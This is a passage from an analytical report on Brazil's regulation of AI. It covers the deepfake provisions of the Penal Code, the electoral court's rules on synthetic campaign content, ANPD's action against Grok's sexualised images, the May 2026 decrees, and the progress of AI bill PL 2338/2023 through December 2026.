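Alkmin and colleagues use a Mexican case to show why specific offences matter. A court there acquitted a man who had made fake sexual images of more than a thousand women, because no rule covered what he did. They write that Brazil has no specific offence either, and point to Article 218-C of the Penal Code, on distributing sexual images without consent. They do not discuss Article 216-B, under which it has been a crime since 2018 to make a montage that places a person in a nude or sexual scene. Brazil's criminal law therefore covers more than no. 6 suggests. Since 2025, the penalty for psychological violence against women has also been heavier when the offender uses AI to alter the victim's image or voice.

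### The electoral court's rules

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court explicitly banned deepfakes in its campaign rules in 2024. Resolution 23,732 forbids synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters the image or voice of a living, dead or fictional person in order to help or harm a candidate, even if the person agreed. Campaigns may use AI for other edits, but they must state clearly that they altered the material and which technology they used.

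Resolution 23,755 of 2026 added a blackout period. From 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it ends, nobody may publish, republish or pay to promote new synthetic content that uses the image, voice or statements of a candidate or public figure. The ban applies even to labelled content. PPC Land's headline mentions only paid advertising, but the rule also covers free posts. Alkmin and colleagues overstate the rule when they describe it as a ban on any circulation of deepfakes in that window. "Dona Maria" is neither a candidate nor a public figure in the ordinary sense, so only the 2024 ban, which mentions fictional people, clearly covers her.

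Compliance seems poor. The Observatório IA nas Eleições, which monitors AI in Brazilian elections, found that 61% of AI-generated political profiles did not disclose that they were made with AI.

### The Grok case and the decrees of May 2026

On 14 January 2026, ANPD received a complaint from Erika Hilton about the chatbot Grok. According to the agency, she alleged that Grok had no effective checks on consent, age or legitimate purpose.

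On 20 January the agency issued a joint recommendation to X with the Federal Public Prosecutor's Office and Senacon, the national consumer protection secretariat. They told the company to stop Grok from producing sexualised images without consent, remove existing ones and suspend the accounts responsible. They also told it to open accessible complaint channels and prepare a data protection impact report. The three bodies argued that X could count as a co-author of the images.

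On 11 February they judged X's response insufficient. The agency then issued a preventive measure to stop Grok from generating sexualised images of children and adolescents, or of identifiable adults without their authorisation. Alkmin and colleagues do not say whether X complied.

That order bound only one company, but on 20 May Decree 12,976 set a similar rule for internet services generally. It forbids them from using AI to generate or modify intimate content of other people, and requires AI-based services to have safeguards that identify and block such requests. Decree 12,975, issued the same day, presumes that a platform is liable for illegal content in paid advertisements, even if nobody has notified it. This would cover cases like the fake Bündchen adverts.

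According to IAPP, the two decrees also empowered the agency to assess how platforms behave systemically and to oversee their duties on digital fraud and AI-generated intimate content. In the Grok case, the agency and its partners had to build their argument from the LGPD, child protection law and consumer law. The agency could now cite an explicit duty to block the request in a case against a similar service.

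## The agency and Brazil's AI bill, 2023 to December 2026

The decrees of May 2026 address specific abuses, such as fake intimate images. Congress has been working on a general AI law since 2023, and the agency has tried from the start to shape it and to become the authority that enforces it.

### The bill and the agency's first response

In 2022 the Senate set up a commission of jurists, which heard more than 50 experts and produced a report of over 900 pages with a draft law. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the draft as PL 2338/2023 on 3 May 2023. Miriam Wimmer, one of the agency's directors, had sat on the commission, so the agency had a link to the bill it was commenting on.

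The draft banned some uses of AI as excessively risky, imposed heavier duties on high-risk ones, and gave rights to people affected by AI systems. It left the executive to choose the enforcing authority.

The agency published its preliminary analysis that July. *Análise preliminar pela Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD)* (Machado, Anjos and colleagues, 2023) found that the bill overlapped with the LGPD on rights, high-risk systems and governance.

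The school that used AI to screen Marina's résumé is an example of how the rights overlap. Article 20 of the LGPD already lets her request a review of a decision that affects her interests, if the school based it solely on automated processing of her data. The bill would also let her contest the result, but only if it had "relevant legal effects" or a significant impact on her interests. Machado and colleagues considered this test stricter and warned of legal uncertainty, because the bill did not mention Article 20. However, the bill was broader in covering recommendations as well as decisions, so Marina could also have contested a rejection by a head teacher who had merely followed the system's recommendation.

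The bill required an algorithmic impact assessment for high-risk systems. This was separate from the LGPD's data protection impact report, and a facial recognition system would need both.

Machado and colleagues concluded that the agency should be the central AI authority. Two regulators might both write rules on the same right, or both punish a company for the same conduct, and the company could then challenge the penalties in court. They cited a joint opinion by the EU's data protection bodies, which recommended data protection authorities as AI supervisors. If Congress chose another body, that body would at least have to work in line with the agency.

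This argument is strong for AI systems that process personal data and weaker for others. A system that controls a power grid, for example, may process none. Machado and colleagues also argue that finding discrimination always requires assessing risks to sensitive data, which is the agency's field. But the grounds of discrimination listed in the bill included age, gender and socioeconomic class, none of which is sensitive data under the LGPD.

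One of their examples is also wrong. They write that errors by Amazon's facial recognition software may have led to at least 28 false accusations and unjust arrests. The number comes from a test by the American Civil Liberties Union that led to no arrests. In the test, the software wrongly matched 28 members of the US Congress with police mugshots.

### The amendments of May 2024

On 24 April 2024 Senator Eduardo Gomes, rapporteur of the Senate's temporary committee on AI, presented a new text. Sector regulators, such as the Central Bank and the telecommunications agency Anatel, would supervise AI in their own fields, and one authority, still unspecified, would coordinate them. Together they would form the SIA, the national system of AI regulation and governance.

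The agency replied in May with 25 pages of amendments, which drew on the July analysis and its Technical Note 16 of 17 October 2023. In ANPD's *PL 2338* (2024), the agency describes itself as the most suitable body to lead the system and claims that its preliminary study laid the foundations for the hybrid model. That is a generous reading of the July analysis, which argued for the benefits of a single authority.

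The amendments would have given the coordinator enough power to make the model less of a hybrid than its name suggests. The coordinator alone would have applied the law's sanctions, its powers over AI would have prevailed over those of other public bodies, and it would have had the final say within the administration on what the law meant. The LGPD gives the agency similar powers over personal data. Sector regulators would have kept their own powers and a right to be heard.

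The agency also changed its position on one criterion for high risk. In 2023, Machado and colleagues cited "high identifiability" of the people affected as evidence that the bill was closely linked to data protection. In 2024, the agency asked the Senate to delete the criterion, arguing that identifiability alone does not show a high impact on fundamental rights.

### What the committee adopted

In late 2024, Gomes presented a revised committee text in *Complementação de Voto*. The revised text adopted many of the agency's definitions but fewer of its proposals about institutions.

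| The agency's proposal, May 2024 | Committee text, late 2024 |
|---|---|
| Add "content" to the outputs that define an AI system | Adopted |
| Replace three definitions with one of general-purpose AI | Agency's wording adopted, but a separate definition of generative AI stays |
| Limit the definition of discrimination to "abusive or unlawful" discrimination | Adopted |
| Restore the right to request a review of AI decisions | Adopted for high-risk systems |
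| Guarantee the authority's financial and administrative autonomy and its directors' fixed terms | Only technical and decision-making autonomy |
| Leave lists of high-risk uses to regulation | List stays in the law |
| Keep a contact officer for AI, modelled on the LGPD's data protection officer | Officer deleted |
| Require a regulatory impact analysis before the authority issues rules | Not adopted |

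The committee text repeats the agency's definition of general-purpose AI word for word, which is the best evidence that the agency influenced the bill. The addition of "content" is weaker evidence because the agency had taken the idea from the OECD and the EU's AI Act. Gomes attributes the changes in this version to amendments by fellow senators, so the case for the agency's influence depends on the matching wording.

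The April text had required an authority with financial autonomy, but the committee dropped that requirement in the late-2024 text. The agency's proposed wording closely followed the 2019 law on regulatory agencies, which did not yet apply to the agency.

No. 3 probably had little influence on any of this, because the agency published it only a week before the committee voted. The technology unit that wrote it also produced Technical Note 16, so ideas may have passed from one to the other, but that influence would have come from the unit's staff rather than the published brief.

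### The Senate text of December 2024

The committee approved the bill on 5 December 2024 and the full Senate approved it on 10 December, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*. Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs* reports that the Senate held a symbolic vote, without a formal count, and that three senators declared their opposition.

The text sorts AI systems by risk:

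- Excessive risk. The law bans these systems outright. They include systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities to induce harmful behaviour, and systems that assess someone's personality or past conduct to predict crime.
- High risk. These include systems that screen job applicants or play a decisive part in selecting students. People affected have the right to an explanation, to contest the result and to a human review.
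- Everything else. People still have the right to know that they are dealing with an AI system, to the protection of their data and to freedom from unlawful discrimination. These rights apply at every level of risk.

In Gomes's version, the ban also covers any system that makes it possible to produce child sexual abuse material, whatever its developer intended. Read literally, this could prohibit a general image model because someone might misuse it.

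A company can do a preliminary assessment to find out which class its system belongs to. Direitos na Rede (2025), a coalition of digital rights groups, describes this as a self-assessment. Under the committee text, the assessment is good practice rather than a duty, although the authorities can demand one. The developer of the tool that screened Marina's résumé could therefore sell it without assessing it, unless an authority demanded an assessment.

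For general-purpose and generative AI, the additional duties depend on "systemic risk", which the committee text defines as potential harm with a significant impact on fundamental rights. Before releasing such a system, its developer must document its tests and the remaining risks, use only lawfully collected data, and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that offers its model to other companies through an API must cooperate with them to reduce risks.

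The agency got the role it wanted, but with less power over other regulators than it had asked for. According to Data Privacy Brasil's *Opinião Legal* (2025), it would coordinate the SIA, issue general rules and regulate AI directly wherever no sector regulator exists. A permanent council would help the regulators cooperate, and a committee of experts would advise them. The Central Bank would presumably supervise a bank's credit-scoring system, while a general chatbot has no obvious sector regulator and would fall to the agency. The agency's role would therefore matter most for generative AI.

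### How the briefs compare with the bill

The Radar contains little about the bill. The English text of no. 3 does not discuss it. In no. 6, Alkmin and colleagues mention it in a short passage on a working group at the Presidency's Secretariat for Digital Policies, which wants the bill to cover deepfakes explicitly.

The group proposes a better definition of synthetic content, more rights for people whose image or voice is used without permission, and a duty on developers of generative AI to assess the risks of deepfakes. A system could generate a nude or sexual image of a real person only if it identified the user and had the depicted person's express consent. Alkmin and colleagues write that these proposals fit their preference for transparency and risk reduction over a general ban. They do not say who should enforce the rules. They add that someone should check the wording and scope of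 the proposals "at the time of publication", which looks like an editor's note left in by mistake.

On four subjects, the briefs can be compared with the bill more directly.

No. 3 calls for detailed documentation of training data. The Senate text requires only a summary, and only for systems with systemic risk, but the summary would be public and compulsory. Marina might learn from it that a developer had used Common Crawl, but not that her forum post was in the collection. The Senate's rule is more likely based on the EU's AI Act, which also requires a public summary, than on no. 3.

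Under Article 19, as quoted in slides from a hearing at the Câmara dos Deputados, a system that generates synthetic content must include an identifier that lets people check the content's authenticity or origin, taking into account the state of the art and the context of use. This requirement fits well with the provenance standards that Alkmin and colleagues recommend. But an identifier can be hidden in the file, so someone who watches a fake video on WhatsApp may never see it, a problem that the EU's disclosure duty for deepfakes addresses. No. 6 appeared more than a year and a half after the Senate vote, so it cannot have influenced Article 19.

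The committee text also exempts AI that a person uses only for private, non-economic purposes. A pupil who makes a fake image of a teacher may fall outside the law, but it would still cover the company that supplied the tool.

The bill partly creates the chain of accountability that Costa and colleagues wanted, by assigning duties to developers, distributors and "appliers", who use a system in their own name or for their own benefit. The clinic whose receptionist uploaded Marina's medical report would be an applier. It would probably also be a controller under the LGPD, so it would have two sets of duties for the same upload. The bill doesn't solve the problem of tracing data once they have passed through several companies.

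**Public data.** The bill leaves the hardest question in no. 3 to the LGPD, because it creates no new legal basis for scraping personal data and expressly preserves people's rights under the LGPD. The committee text also excludes research and development before a system goes on the market, which is when most scraping takes place. That exclusion is hard to reconcile with Gomes's rejection of other amendments on the ground that the law should cover every phase of AI.

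The duty to use lawfully collected data would still have an effect. A developer that scraped Marina's diagnosis without a legal basis and released a model with systemic risk would break both the LGPD and the AI law. Machado and colleagues warned about this double exposure in 2023, and it supports their case for having the same regulator handle both laws.

### The agency's own rule-making

The agency can regulate much of AI without waiting for Congress, because the LGPD already covers systems that process personal data. AI was item 19 on its regulatory agenda for 2023–2024 and moved up to item 7 for 2025–2026.

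By ANPD's count, its call for input on AI and automated decisions drew 99 contributions on the government's consultation platform and 25 more as PDFs by email. The 15 questions covered the LGPD's principles, legal bases, data subjects' rights, and good practice and governance. These topics include the main gaps in the briefs. A binding resolution could, for instance, specify which grounds in Article 11 a developer may use for health data scraped from the web.

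Unlike the AI bill, a resolution under the LGPD could not regulate systems that use no personal data, and it could not give the agency authority over other regulators' work.

### The bill in the Chamber of Deputies

The bill went to the Chamber of Deputies after the Senate vote. A special committee held 12 public hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025. Data Privacy Brasil (2025), a research organisation, concluded from the hearings that Brazil was developing an approach distinct from both American self-regulation and the more centralised European model. Regional and international seminars began in October.

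In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week because the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still drafting his report (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*, 2026). Motta also made progress conditional on prior talks with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). These talks matter because if the Chamber amends a Senate bill, the bill returns to the Senate, which can reject the changes.

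By mid-July Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections. The LGPD, the electoral court's rules and the decrees of May 2026 all applied in the meantime, so Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) overstated the effect in calling it a regulatory vacuum for companies. Ribeiro was still rapporteur in late August, during the campaign, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026).

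As of early December 2026, the AI bill was still pending. The Chamber passed a technology bill that month, but it concerned digital markets.

The legislature ends on 31 January 2027. The AI bill should survive, because the Chamber's rules exempt bills from the Senate from the archiving that follows, but the special committee will dissolve, as temporary committees do when a legislature ends. Unless the Chamber votes before then, its new members may have to set up another committee and choose a rapporteur, who need not keep Ribeiro's draft.

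Two other bills overlap with this one. The government has proposed its own bill on AI governance. Under the Constitution, only the president can propose laws that create or restructure bodies of the federal executive, so a law that began in the Senate and gave the agency new duties could be challenged in court. A government bill avoids that problem.

The other bill is PL 6706/25, by the deputy Amom Mandel. In August 2026 the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a version that would amend Brazil's internet law to extend data protection rules to data used by AI systems, according to Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial* (2026). This would change little for personal data, because the LGPD already covers their use in AI systems, as the order against Meta showed.

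### Whether the agency is the right authority

The best argument for making the agency the coordinator is that it already does part of the job. It has dealt with Meta's training data and Grok's images, and its mandate covers banks, hospitals, schools and government departments. A new body would have to gain that experience while negotiating the limits of its authority with the agency. The Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, CGI.br, which includes representatives of government, business, civil society and academia, supports the choice of the agency and welcomes the bill's decentralised design.

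The more serious doubt is about the agency's capacity. It got its first 200 career posts only in 2026, when the Digital ECA and the May decrees also added to its work. Its main inspection of Meta was still open in 2025. The AI law would also require it to issue general rules, directly supervise every field without its own regulator, and coordinate the regulators of all the others. Some of those regulators are older and larger than the agency and, under the committee text, would not be subordinate to it.

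Data Privacy Brasil commissioned its legal opinion partly to find out how to divide powers between the agency and sector regulators without overlap. For example, if a hospital's diagnostic tool gave worse results for Black patients, the health regulator and the agency would both have good reason to act. Data Privacy Brasil also asked whether the general law on regulatory agencies needed to change to fit the agency's new role.

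The agency is more independent than it was when the Senate voted, because its conversion into a regulatory agency in 2025 gave it, by another route, most of what it had requested in May 2024. But legal autonomy does not guarantee an adequate budget, and the agency will have to supervise AI used by the government that proposes its funding.
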